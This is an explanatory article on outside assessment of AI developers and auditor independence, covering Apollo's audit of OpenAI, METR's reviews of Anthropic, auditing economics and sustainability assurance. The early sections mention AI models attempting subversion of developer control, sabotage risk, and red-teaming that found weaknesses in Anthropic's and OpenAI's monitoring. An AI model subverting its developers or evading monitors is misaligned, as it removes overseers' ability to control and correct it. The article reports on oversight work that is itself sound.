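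The two accounts overlap more than their tone suggests. The dispute is about reinforcement learning, the part of training in which a model learns from rewards for its answers. Chen confirmed that the run was the largest of this kind that OpenAI had done, but it could still be one part of one model's training. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports that neither side has publicly named a specific request that OpenAI refused.

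Whether the run is enough depends on which claim Apollo is testing. OpenAI asked it to assess four:

- training did not reward models for subversion, meaning attempts to undermine their developers' control;
- strong tests do not provoke subversion;
- models have not attempted it during internal use;
- the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

Records of one reinforcement learning run are direct evidence on the first claim, but only for that model. They don't cover what other models did when OpenAI's staff used them at work, so the third claim needs different evidence. OpenAI described the assessment as having two stages, and a narrow start would fit that plan if the second stage is wider, but Meinke's complaint was about the full scope. Nightingale expects that Apollo will probably have to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion. Apollo's terms allow it to publish that, which would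 be more useful to readers than a confident verdict based on too little evidence.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

In October, a month before OpenAI announced its assessors, it dismissed Korbak and two other safety researchers, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both accounts. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. They dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak reports being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replying that talking to METR was the job. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

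The public evidence doesn't show which account is right. Both could be partly true, since a person whose job is to brief outsiders can still share something the rules forbid. Whether the dismissals were justified may matter less for outside assessment than how they affected other employees. The three researchers wrote that they feared that communications about their dismissal had discouraged open disagreement about safety. If they are right, Apollo's approved interviewees may be more cautious than OpenAI's written terms require.

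### How METR tries to stay independent

Both companies list METR as an assessor, and it has some of the strictest funding rules. METR states on its website that it has not accepted funding from AI companies, and that it can't take donations made by employees of leading AI developers or at their direction. Its funding comes mostly from foundations and individual donors, with a small income from a contract to give technical help to the European AI Office. It also has a conflict of interest policy and promises to disclose in its reports any conflict it couldn't remove.

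METR's donations are large enough that it can turn down fees without laying anyone off. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to METR's *Updates*. A smaller firm that refused payment might not be able to do the work.

METR accepts significant free use of models from the companies it assesses, both for evaluations and for its own research and engineering. If a developer withdrew this, METR could probably buy access to released models at the normal price. It couldn't buy access to unreleased models, internal records or staff, which only the developer can grant. This dependence is harder to remove than a dependence on fees, which donations could replace.

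Some critics doubt METR's independence on other grounds. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has pointed to its ties with Anthropic's investors and staff. The funding rules don't fully address this concern, because they cover developers' employees but not everyone with a stake in a developer. Personal ties are also common in a field where few people have the expertise to do the work.

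METR's record gives some evidence that it hasn't lost access by criticising developers. In March 2026 it reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses. In May it published an unfavourable review of an Anthropic risk report. Anthropic still gave it employee-like access in October. OpenAI signed its November agreement with METR less than a month after METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had reported new weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring. But METR is well known, so a developer that shut it out would attract attention, and an obscure assessor might have less protection.

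### What METR's reviews of Anthropic found

In October 2025, METR reviewed Anthropic's first report on sabotage risk, the risk that a model would take harmful actions on its own initiative. Anthropic argued that this risk was very low but not negligible for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and that the assessment would also hold for some future models. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) records that Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could see what the public version left out.

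METR agreed with Anthropic's risk assessment, but for many of Anthropic's claims, its reviewers had to assume the company was answering their questions in good faith. They warned that their methods wouldn't hold up against a developer trying to game the review. They also thought the kind of evidence in the report would no longer be enough once models could subvert tests or safeguards. METR therefore judged Anthropic's argument to be sound if the facts Anthropic gave were correct, without a full audit of those facts.

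The review of May 2026 was less favourable. METR examined one section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, in which the company argued that Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research and development. METR, which had access to non-public material, concluded that the report didn't adequately support this claim. This finding doesn't show that the risk was high.

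METR published two versions of this review. The original covered Anthropic's report as METR first received it. METR then expected Anthropic to revise the public report, so it wrote an updated version that took account of the planned changes. In the updated *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR still found the support inadequate.

Someone who read the original review alongside the updated report would find criticisms of passages Anthropic had since changed. Someone who read only the updated review wouldn't know what the assessor had originally objected to, and Anthropic's first attempt would look better than it was. METR (2026) recommends the original review. Both versions of the review include an appendix explaining how they differ.

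The updated review also required some trust, because METR published it before Anthropic released the revised report. METR could only say that it expected the public text to match the planned changes in content. It promised a further review if any difference materially affected its opinion.

METR had handled an earlier case in much the same way. In March 2026 it reviewed two versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6, the one from 11 February and a new one Anthropic sent on 3 March, and published both reviews (METR, 2026). Assessors want developers to fix their reports after criticism, so such revisions will probably continue. Publishing both reviews lets readers see what the developer changed and what the assessor thought of the result.

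## Do auditors go easier on the organisation that hires them?

METR criticised one of Anthropic's risk reports in May 2026 and still received employee-like access in October. That is encouraging, but one well-known assessor is weak evidence of how assessors usually behave. There are far more cases in accounting, credit ratings, factory inspections and pollution control, where researchers have mostly found that auditors go easier on an organisation that chooses or pays them. The size of the effect varies greatly, and researchers disagree about whether some kinds of payment have any effect.

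### The incentive in numbers

Suppose an auditor finds a serious problem at a client whose contract pays 100 a year for three more years. A strict report raises the chance of losing the client by 30 percentage points, so its expected cost is 0.3 × 300, or 90. A lenient report has a 5% chance of being exposed, which would cost the auditor 1,000 in fines and lawsuits, so its expected cost is 50. An auditor who cared only about money would therefore be lenient.

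More generally, leniency pays when

d × F > e × P

where d is the rise in the chance of dismissal after a strict report, F is the future income at stake, e is the chance of exposure and P is the penalty.

| Situation | Expected cost of a strict report | Expected cost of a lenient report | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The client can dismiss the auditor | 90 | 50 | Lenient |
| The client can't dismiss the auditor | 0 | 50 | Strict |
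| The client can dismiss the auditor, but the chance of exposure is 20% | 90 | 200 | Strict |
| As in the row above, but the auditor also sells the client consulting work worth 200 a year | 270 | 200 | Lenient |

The fee in this example doesn't depend on the verdict, so a ban like OpenAI's on paying for favourable findings wouldn't change the incentive. The calculation leaves out the auditor's conscience and the cost of doing an audit properly, and that cost mattered in the best experiment on the subject.

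### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. The factory hired and paid an auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure pollution in the air and waste water, and report to the state regulator. On paper, the scheme had safeguards, such as barring audit firms from working for the same plant for more than three years in a row and letting the regulator strike off auditors who filed false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit. A proper one at a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost an estimated 40,000, so many auditors evidently weren't taking all the readings.

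For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system. Their experiment covered 473 plants around the state's two largest cities in 2009 and 2010, with 233 randomly assigned to the new rules and the other 240 left under the old ones.

Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit. Staff from independent engineering colleges then made unannounced visits, typically ten days after the auditor's, to repeat a random 20% of the readings. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the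 average at 45,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges made the same checks at plants under the old rules, where auditors weren't expecting them. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found that 59% did. The auditors had also placed 73% of their readings between 75% and 100% of the limit, low enough for a plant to pass but not so low as to look suspicious. Only 19% of the colleges' readings fell in that range.

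Across all pollutants, the colleges found 56% of readings within the limits at these plants, while the auditors had reported about 85%. The new rules cut this gap by 81%, from 29 percentage points to about five. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once. These firms reported higher pollution at plants assigned to them than at plants that had hired them, so a better class of auditor doesn't explain the change.

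About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly because their waste water was cleaner. The dirtiest plants made nearly all of the reductions, so the share of readings within the limits barely rose. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator, which rarely threatened to close a plant that was slightly over the limit but issued closure warnings or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit. Part of the average reduction reflects a few very dirty plants under the old rules. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, although other samples from those plants suggest that the high readings were real.

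Every plant under the new rules got all the changes at once, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. The sample was too small to test the changes separately, and they probably depend on one another. If plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would win business despite repeat checks. Higher pay without checks would let an auditor skip the work and keep the money. An assigned auditor whose fee didn't cover the laboratory tests would have little reason to run them.

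There is some weaker evidence on two of the parts. Reported pollution at plants under the new rules rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began, though anything else that changed for those plants at the same time could have contributed. Audit firms the colleges had recently checked also began to report more accurately at plants under the old rules, perhaps because they realised the colleges might visit those plants too.

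The Gujarat experiment is strong evidence that auditors respond to incentives, but a poor guide to the size of the effect elsewhere. The old system was so bad that regulators, auditors and plants all agreed its reports were unreliable. The experiment also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues accept that the checkers might eventually start colluding with the auditors.

### When only the payer changes

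Big brands commonly send inspectors to their suppliers' factories to look for child labour, blocked fire exits and other breaches of a code of conduct. Sometimes the brand pays for the inspection, and sometimes the factory or its agent does. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 of these inspections at 5,819 factories in 66 countries, all by one large auditing company. Inspectors reported 8% fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid, about 5.9 per visit instead of 6.5.

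The analysis compares each factory with itself at different times, so a tendency for better-run factories to pay for their own inspections wouldn't explain the gap. The brand nearly always decided who paid, and interviews suggested that it didn't base the decision on the factory's record. But the choice wasn't random, and a brand that pays for an inspection may also want a tougher one.

Several other factors affected the number of reported violations about as much as who paid for the audit. Teams reported 4% fewer violations when a member had inspected the factory before, and all-female teams reported about 6% more than all-male teams. Better-trained teams also reported more.

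The 8% is not directly comparable with the 81% in Gujarat because the two figures measure different things. The Gujarat figure is a fall in false passes, which the colleges could identify by repeating the measurements. Nobody reinspected the factories in the supply-chain study, so the number of violations that inspectors missed under either payer is unknown. The inspectors also worked for the same company whoever paid, whereas the Gujarat reform changed who chose the auditor, how much the auditor earned and who checked the work.

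Credit ratings, which grade bonds on how likely the borrower is to repay, offer a cleaner comparison of payers. Investors paid the rating agency S&P for its ratings until 1974, when it began charging the companies that issued the bonds. Its rival Moody's had begun charging issuers four years earlier. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds before and after S&P's switch. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's while investors paid S&P, and the difference disappeared once issuers paid. Because Moody's charged issuers throughout, a general improvement in bonds or looser standards across the industry wouldn't explain why S&P's ratings caught up.

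S&P's ratings rose by an average of about 20% of a rating category, which Jiang and colleagues estimate reduced the borrower's interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points. S&P raised its ratings only where the conflict of interest was greater, for bonds that probably brought in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better grade. This is good evidence that payment mattered, but it doesn't show which ratings were right, because S&P may have been too strict when investors were paying.

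The Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) defends the newer arrangement, arguing that charging issuers gives investors a stronger and less biased signal than the alternatives. It points out that lower-rated securities defaulted more often over ten years, even among the mortgage securities at the centre of the 2008 financial crisis. This shows that the agencies put the securities in roughly the right order, but not that each grade matched the actual risk of default. If 5% of top-rated bonds default and 20% of middling ones do, the order is correct, but an investor who expected almost no defaults among the top-rated bonds has still been misled.

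The defenders have a stronger case when they doubt that investors would be neutral if they paid for ratings. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, found that Egan-Jones, an agency that investors pay, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Capital rules make it costly for some investors to hold low-rated bonds, so they benefit from generous ratings on high-yield bonds. An agency's ownership can also affect its ratings. Two shareholders held about 23.5% of Moody's between 2001 and 2010, and Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou (2015), in *Does it matter who owns Moody's?*, found that Moody's was more generous than S&P to companies in which those shareholders had important stakes.

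### Shopping for a favourable opinion

Instead of pressuring its auditor, a client may choose or change auditors to get a more favourable conclusion, a practice called opinion shopping. Early US studies compared the last opinion from a company's old auditor with the first from its new one. The new opinions weren't generally more favourable, so researchers concluded that opinion shopping didn't work.

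Lennox (2000), in *Do companies successfully engage in opinion-shopping?*, argued that the opinion a company receives after switching auditors should be compared with the one it would have received had it stayed, not with the previous year's. For example, a company in decline might have had a 40% chance of an unfavourable opinion last year, and this year face a 60% chance with its old auditor but 45% with a new one. Switching cuts its risk by 15 percentage points, but a comparison with last year would show a 5-point rise and make the switch look like a failure.

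Lennox therefore used data on companies that changed auditors and companies that didn't to estimate

P(unfavourable opinion if the company switches) − P(unfavourable opinion if it stays)

for each company. If companies shop, they should switch more often when this number is negative. UK companies did. Lennox (2002), in *Opinion Shopping and Audit Committees*, then found the same pattern in the United States between 1996 and 1998, although US companies must promptly disclose a change of auditor and any recent disagreements with the old one. He estimated that shopping motivated 17% of auditor dismissals. These dismissals came later in the reporting period than others, perhaps because companies waited until they could tell which way the old auditor was leaning.

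The audit committee, the part of the board that oversees the auditor, is supposed to prevent this. Lennox found that committees were less likely to approve dismissals that looked like opinion shopping. But independent members were more likely to leave committees that had objected. They may have resigned in protest, or managers may have pushed them out.

The 17% is an estimate from a statistical model that can't include everything a company knows about its auditors. Still, the method has produced similar results elsewhere. Garcia Osma, Gill-de-Albornoz Noguer and colleagues (2022), in *Opinion-shopping*, applied it to Spanish companies and found successful shopping between audit firms, but not between partners, the senior accountants who lead individual audits. An earlier study in China found it among partners as well, so the opportunities seem to vary by market.

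### Bias that auditors don't notice

Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, argue that auditors are more often unconsciously biased than deliberately corrupt. On this view, auditors don't usually know the right answer and decide whether to report it, as the discussion so far has assumed. People who want to reach a conclusion notice the evidence for it and examine contrary evidence more critically, and they sincerely believe the result. Auditors also usually judge figures that the client has already prepared, and people are more willing to accept someone else's biased proposal than to make one themselves.

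Small concessions can then grow. Moore and colleagues describe an auditor who lets a borderline practice pass in the first year. In the second, the client goes slightly over the line, and objecting would call the auditor's earlier decision into question. In the third, the auditor approves a clear breach and hopes that the client will fix it. By the fourth, the auditor and client are covering it up together. This is a hypothesis about how scandals such as the collapse of the energy company Enron develop, not a record of what happened there. If it is right, the threat of punishment will do little to deter the auditor in the early years, when the auditor doesn't think there is anything to punish.

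Laboratory experiments support part of this account. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) gave 139 professional auditors five difficult accounting cases. They told half to imagine that the company had hired them, and the other half that an outside investor had. The first group approved the company's accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for the second. The cases were hypothetical and no fee was at stake. The auditors had good reason to be careful, because they had recently joined from Arthur Andersen, the audit firm that shut down after the Enron scandal, and their consent forms mentioned bias.

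A second experiment tested the effect of loyalty separately from that of money. Members of the public advised either the buyer or the seller of a company, then gave the researchers a private estimate of its value. They earned a bonus for coming close to an expert panel's valuation, which was $14 million. The sellers' advisers estimated $17.6 million on average and the buyers' advisers $9.8 million. Advisers on a fixed fee were not measurably less biased than those whose pay depended on their client, but the experiment had only 56 advisers in three payment groups and could easily have missed a moderate effect of money. The advisers suspected that they were biased, but the sellers' advisers guessed that their bias was less than a third of the actual gap between their estimates and the experts' valuation.

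Even experienced auditors seem to go easier on clients. Newswise describes a study by Salterio and Koch of 144 German auditors, all with at least four years' experience of signing audit opinions. The more an auditor valued good relations with clients, the smaller the correction they proposed to a set of problematic accounts. Pressure from the client and pressure from the audit firm both reduced scrutiny, according to the Smith School of Business. An audit firm that promises independence can therefore weaken it by the way it manages its staff.

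### Reputation, liability and the dispute over fees

Defenders of client-paid auditing usually argue that an auditor caught being lenient loses far more than one fee. Suppose the auditor in the opening example has 20 clients of the same size, worth 6,000 in future fees in total, and would lose a fifth of them if exposed. That adds 1,200 to the penalty and raises the expected cost of leniency from 50 to 110, which makes strictness the better choice. With only two clients, the expected cost is 56 and leniency is still more profitable.

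Reputation works this way only if clients want an auditor whom readers trust. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that they do, even in Gujarat, where audit firms with a reputation for accuracy could charge more. They expect reputation to work better in markets with a few large audit firms, but add that US experience shows it isn't enough without regulation. Before the Enron scandal, regulators found that Arthur Andersen had conspired to hide the true accounts of Waste Management, which had overstated its earnings by $1.43 billion. Andersen had an internal group to enforce standards, but the firm's leaders overruled it on Enron.

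In 2006, Moore and colleagues suggested that the threat of ruin doesn't always deter auditors because it is distant and uncertain, while losing a client hurts immediately. Ruin also falls on the whole firm, whereas an individual partner's career may depend on one client. Lawsuits had become less threatening too, because a 1995 US law reduced the share of investors' losses that an audit firm might have to pay. The reputation argument implies that larger audit firms resist pressure better, but studies of whether they do had been inconclusive.

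The evidence on fees is also divided. By 1999, consulting and other non-audit services brought in 66% of the big accounting firms' revenue, and critics suspected that auditors were protecting this income. Moore and colleagues cite three studies that link high consulting fees to biased judgement and six that dispute the link. The six are a reason to doubt that bigger fees make an auditor more lenient, but they are weaker evidence on whether client-paid auditors are lenient in general. Companies throughout the US market hire and pay their own auditors, so comparing auditors who earn more from a client with auditors who earn less can't show how either would behave if somebody else had hired them.

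Researchers also disagree about what to do while the evidence is incomplete. The accounting researcher Mark Nelson argued for collecting more data before changing the system. Bazerman, Moore and colleagues replied in *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated* (2006) that doing nothing was riskier than reform. The Gujarat experiment has since strengthened the case that reform can work, but it tested several reforms together in a badly run market. The big accounting firms may have less room for improvement.

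### What is known about AI assessors

No published study appears to compare AI assessors' findings by who paid them, and a good one would be hard to do. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as Gujarat's, a researcher would need roughly 35 to 40 assessments with each kind of payer, and about 450 to detect one as small as the eight-point gap among the Andersen auditors. By November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had announced a combined seven embedded arrangements. The researcher would also need a way to tell which verdicts were too lenient.

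Gujarat's colleges could identify false reports because the law set a limit for each pollutant and two competent teams could measure emissions from the same chimney. Parts of an AI assessment can be checked in the same way. For example, a second team can send the same harmful prompts to the same version of a model and count the failures. But there is no agreed standard for deciding whether the risk of sabotage is "very low", so two honest assessors could disagree. The auditors' experiment deliberately used ambiguous cases, where unconscious bias can most easily affect judgement.

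The small market both strengthens and weakens the incentive to be lenient. An assessor with two or three possible clients can't easily replace one it loses, and has few others whose trust it needs to keep. But developers also have few assessors to choose from, so a prominent one like METR is harder to drop. In the opening example, strictness is the better choice for the assessor if a strict report raises the chance of dismissal by less than about 17 percentage points.

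An assessor that refuses payment, as METR does, still has an incentive to go easy on the developer, because it can lose access. If access is worth as much to METR as 100 a year is to the auditor in the example, the calculation gives the same result. Paying assessors from a central fund would not remove this incentive if the developer still chose who got access.

The experiment with buyers' and sellers' advisers suggests that working on someone's behalf can bias a person even when the fee is fixed. But those advisers had first argued for one side, whereas nobody has asked METR to argue that Anthropic is safe. The result applies more directly to assessors with a second role, such as Goodfire at OpenAI and Accenture at Anthropic.

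## How do sustainability reports handle the same choices?

Companies that publish sustainability reports also tend to hire the people who check them. When assurance is voluntary, the company decides who does the checking, which figures they check, what rules (criteria) those figures must follow and how thorough the check is.

Assurance providers check the figures at one of two levels of thoroughness. In limited assurance, which US accountants call a review, the provider concludes that it found nothing to suggest the figures need a material change, meaning one large enough to affect a reader's decision. In reasonable assurance, which they call an examination, the provider states that, in its opinion, the figures follow the criteria in all material respects.

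The two levels also involve different amounts of work. Suppose a company's electricity use grew by 35% in a year, but it forgot to count one site and reported a total 4% too low. A reviewer who compared the total with last year's would see growth of about 30%, which might not look odd at a company that was building quickly. A provider giving reasonable assurance would normally also trace a sample of figures back to bills and meters and check the list of sites for gaps, so it would have a better chance of finding the mistake.

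### Alphabet's assurance letter

Google's parent company, Alphabet (2026), obtains assurance for what it calls "specific environmental data". The accounting firm Ernst & Young reviewed the figures for 2025 and signed its letter on 22 June 2026. The table below covers the main passages of the firm's *Independent Accountants’ Review Report*.

| Passage | What it means for a reader |
|---|---|
| Ernst & Young addresses the letter to Alphabet's board and management | The client is the company, not the public |
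| Management is responsible for the figures | Alphabet calculated them, and Ernst & Young only reviewed them |
| The work was mainly analysis, questions to staff and a study of the data systems | Ernst & Young mentions no site visits or repeat measurements |
| The level of assurance is "substantially lower" than in an examination | This is limited assurance, so there is no opinion that the figures are right |
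| Different acceptable techniques can give "materially different measurements" | Two honest companies could report different totals for the same activity |
| There is no conclusion on the rest of Alphabet's environmental report | Other claims in the report fall outside this review |
| Ernst & Young is "not aware of any material modifications that should be made" | This is the conclusion |

The letter covers energy, water and three kinds of greenhouse gas emissions. Scope 1 emissions come directly from the company's operations, such as its generators and vehicles. Scope 2 emissions come mostly from generating the electricity it buys. Scope 3 emissions come from its suppliers, business travel and other indirect sources.

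Alphabet reports its scope 2 emissions in two ways. The location-based figure, 15.1 million tonnes, uses the average emissions of the grids where Alphabet uses electricity. The market-based figure, 2.8 million tonnes, accounts for the clean energy it buys under contract. Ernst & Young reviewed both, so a reader can use either. But Alphabet's "total operational emissions" of 2.9 million tonnes adds only the market-based figure to scope 1. With the location-based figure, the total would be more than five times as high.

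Alphabet also reports that it procured 100% of its electricity from renewable sources. It calculated this figure with its own method, which counts renewable electricity already in the local grids (about a quarter of the total) and lets extra purchases in one region make up for a shortage in another. A different schedule in the same appendix allocates renewable electricity by region, which puts the share at 83% worldwide and only 15% in Asia Pacific. The two percentages don't conflict, because they are calculated differently. Ernst & Young found no sign that Alphabet had misapplied its own method, but that conclusion doesn't mean the method was the best way to judge how clean the company's electricity was.

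Scope 3 depends heavily on estimates. Data from suppliers and other partners accounted for about 2% of the calculation for purchased goods and services, and about 7% for capital goods such as servers. Alphabet combined capital goods and the use of its products into one line for confidentiality, and that line makes up more than half of scope 3.

Some of the claims readers are most likely to remember aren't in the schedules that Ernst & Young reviewed. On the web page for its *2026 Environmental Report* (2026), Google highlights 12 gigawatts of newly contracted clean energy and 58 million tonnes of avoided emissions, but neither figure is in the schedules. Alphabet also left its progress towards its own environmental goals out of the schedules. This matters because Google measures that progress with a narrower total. ESG Dive reports that the total excludes some food and other purchases that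 Google considers "peripheral" to its operations or hard to influence.

Companies can choose different data for outside review. Alphabet's reviewed schedules include water use at dozens of named data centre locations. Microsoft also publishes water and electricity use by location, but in the second section of its *2026 Environmental Data Fact Sheet* (2026). According to Microsoft's *2026 Environmental Sustainability Report* (2026), the accounting firm Deloitte reviewed "specified information" in the first section. A reader who knew only that each company had hired a big accounting firm would miss this difference.

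### Mistral's life-cycle study

Mistral's *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (July 2025) reports the results of a life-cycle study, which adds up a product's environmental effects from manufacture to use. The company estimates that its Mistral Large 2 model had caused 20,400 tonnes of emissions and used 281,000 cubic metres of water by January 2025. Each additional answer of 400 tokens (word fragments) from its assistant, Le Chat, caused 1.14 grams of emissions and used 45 millilitres of water.

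The consultancy Carbone 4 did the study with support from ADEME, France's agency for ecological transition. Two other consultancies, Resilio and Hubblo, reviewed it. Mistral describes Carbone 4 as a collaborator, but Carbone 4's *A New Milestone for Environmental Transparency in Generative AI* (2025) describes the work as done "on behalf of Mistral AI", which makes Mistral the client.

Mistral and Carbone 4 also describe the review differently. Mistral says that the two consultancies "peer-reviewed" the study, while Carbone 4 calls their work an "independent audit". In academic peer review, a journal editor normally picks the reviewers, and an audit normally ends with a formal conclusion. In their announcements, neither company gives such a conclusion or says who chose and paid the reviewers. The study still deserves to be taken seriously because a public agency and two specialist firms were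 involved, but readers can't tell how independent the reviewers were or how much of the data they checked.

Mistral called its study's result a first approximation and said it had to estimate the effects of making GPUs, the chips that run AI models, because no reliable inventory existed. Hubblo and several research groups later took GPUs apart to get better data. In ADEME's *Life cycle assessments of GPUs for artificial intelligence*, the closer analysis of one common chip, the A100, changed its estimated carbon footprint by less than 2%, but changed estimates of other effects, especially metal use, by up to 33%. The missing data may therefore have affected Mistral's carbon figure less than its figures on scarce materials.

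Mistral recommends that developers disclose the total effect of training a model separately from the added effect of each use. But the 20,400 tonnes it presents as the footprint of training also includes 18 months of use, so the figure doesn't show how much training alone contributed.

### Google's five drops of water

A month later, Google published far lower figures for its Gemini assistant. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, estimated that the median text prompt used 0.24 watt-hours of energy and 0.26 millilitres of water (about five drops), and caused 0.03 grams of emissions.

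| | Mistral | Google |
|---|---|---|
| What it measured | A 400-token answer | The median text prompt, of unstated length |
| Emissions | 1.14 g | 0.03 g |
| Water | 45 mL | 0.26 mL |
| Method for electricity | Location-based | Market-based |
| Water counted | Includes upstream uses | Only cooling at data centres |
| Outside check | Two consultancies | None |

Google's energy figure is more complete than many earlier ones. AI chips accounted for 0.14 watt-hours. Elsworth and colleagues added 0.06 for ordinary processors and memory, 0.02 for idle machines kept ready for busy periods, and 0.02 for cooling and other overheads. Counting only the chips in Google's most efficient data centres would have given 0.10. The figure excludes training, users' own devices and the networks outside Google's control.

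Google's "median" energy per prompt is the average for one model. Google calculated the average energy per prompt for each model behind Gemini, ranked the models by that average, and reported the figure for the model that served the middle prompt. It did not rank individual prompts by energy use.

Suppose a small model answers 60% of prompts at 0.2 watt-hours each, a medium one answers 30% at 0.5 and a large one answers 10% at 5. The reported median would be 0.2, but the mean would be 0.77. If the small model's share fell to 49% and the medium one's rose to 41%, the median would rise to 0.5, while the mean would rise only to 0.80. Elsworth and colleagues chose the median because a few very heavy prompts can distort the mean, which is sensible for describing a typical user. But multiplying the median by the number of prompts doesn't give the service's total energy use.

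Critics objected most strongly to the figures for water and carbon. For *Google says a typical AI text prompt only uses 5 drops*, Calma interviewed Shaolei Ren and Alex de Vries-Gao, two researchers whose earlier work Google had cited. Google had described its water figure as orders of magnitude below earlier estimates of 45 millilitres, from Mistral, and 50 millilitres, from research Ren had co-written. Ren pointed out that the 50 included water used to generate electricity, which Google had left out, and accused the company of "hiding the critical information".

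Ren was right that the comparison was unfair. Elsworth and colleagues also compared their figure with the top of the range, 50 millilitres, although they report elsewhere in the paper that the same research estimated 10 to 50. That research concerned GPT-3, a much older model. But the water used to generate electricity, which Google's figure leaves out, probably explains only part of the gap. TechRadar's *Today I learned a single Google Gemini query uses about five drops* cites a US government laboratory's estimate that generating electricity for US data centres in 2023 took about 12 times as much water as cooling them. If the same ratio applied to Google, the total would be about 3.4 millilitres per prompt, which is 13 times the published figure but still well below the research's low estimate of 10.

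The two researchers also thought that Google should have published location-based emissions. The paper gives only a market-based result, but it includes the figures needed to calculate a location-based one. Google's location-based rate for 2024 was 345 grams per kilowatt-hour, compared with a market-based rate of 94. At the higher rate, a median prompt causes about 0.09 grams of emissions, including the paper's 0.01 grams for hardware and other sources. That is roughly three times the headline figure. "Hiding" is therefore too strong a word for the carbon result, though few readers would do the calculation. In *An example of what I consider a misleading article about AI*, the blogger Andy Masley similarly objected that the word implies Google deliberately withheld the information.

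In *The environmental impact of Google Gemini AI text prompts*, Mytton thought that market-based emissions made sense for a worldwide average and that water figures commonly cover only the site itself. But Mytton also thought that by leaving out the location-based result, Google made it too easy to accuse the company of concealment.

Google declined to answer most of Calma's questions on the record. In a statement quoted in ITdaily's *Google Juggles Numbers to Minimize Environmental Impact of AI*, the company called the earlier water research "flawed" and said that broad assumptions could produce rough estimates but not precise comparisons. That is a fair reason for Google to measure its own machines directly, but it doesn't justify comparing cooling water alone with a total that includes water used by power stations.

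Google's choice of comparison also affected how impressive the energy figure looked. Elsworth and colleagues described 0.24 watt-hours as substantially lower than many public estimates, and some of the estimates they list are 3 watt-hours or more. But they also list two recent figures for ChatGPT, 0.3 from Epoch AI and 0.34 from Sam Altman. Altman didn't explain how he got his figure, so Google can't be sure whether its product does better. Google also reported that energy per median prompt had fallen 33-fold in a year, but its total environmental impact grew over a similar period. Calma reports that the emissions Google counts towards its goals rose by 11% in 2024, and TechRadar reports that Google's water consumption rose by 34% in 2025.

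According to TechRadar, Google acknowledged in its fine print that no independent third party had verified the per-prompt data. Alphabet pays for limited assurance of its annual totals, but its estimate of five drops of water per prompt, probably its best-known environmental figure, had no such assurance.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic will have to publish

OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed little about their emissions, but a California law may soon change that. Companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue that do business in the state had to report their scope 1 and scope 2 emissions by 10 November 2026. The regulator plans to publish the filings in early February, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces human rights complaint over climate emissions*.

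These first filings may disappoint readers. According to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Foundational SB 253 And SB 261 Regulation* (2026), the regulator accepts them with or without limited assurance. Companies that weren't collecting the data in December 2024 also get relief from enforcement in the first year, and a company can use the regulator's online form to say that it doesn't plan to report.

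Even a complete filing could leave out most of an AI developer's emissions. A developer that rents computers from a cloud company would usually count emissions from their electricity as scope 3, or supply-chain, emissions, because the cloud company operates the machines. California had planned to require scope 3 reports from 2027. Just before the November deadline, a federal appeals court upheld the current reporting requirement but ruled against the scope 3 requirement, according to Marketplace's *How much is AI contributing to climate change?* (2026). The state can still appeal. Cloud companies' reports won't provide the missing figures, because they don't generally separate AI from the companies' other work.

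### Does assurance make reports more accurate?

A simple comparison of assured and unassured reports can't show whether assurance makes reports more accurate. A company that pays for assurance voluntarily may already have better records, more staff or more demanding investors, and any of these could make its report more accurate even if the assurance provider changed nothing.

Restatements, in which a company revises figures it has already published, are an obvious but confusing measure of errors. For example, two groups of companies might each publish 20 errors. In the first group, assurance providers find ten of them. The second group has no assurance, and its own staff find four. The assured reports will look worse because they have more corrections, even though they have ten errors left and the others have 16. A few years later, the pattern could reverse if the assured companies had learned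 to avoid mistakes. A researcher therefore needs to know when each company first bought assurance, and whether each restatement corrected a mistake or only reflected a change of method.

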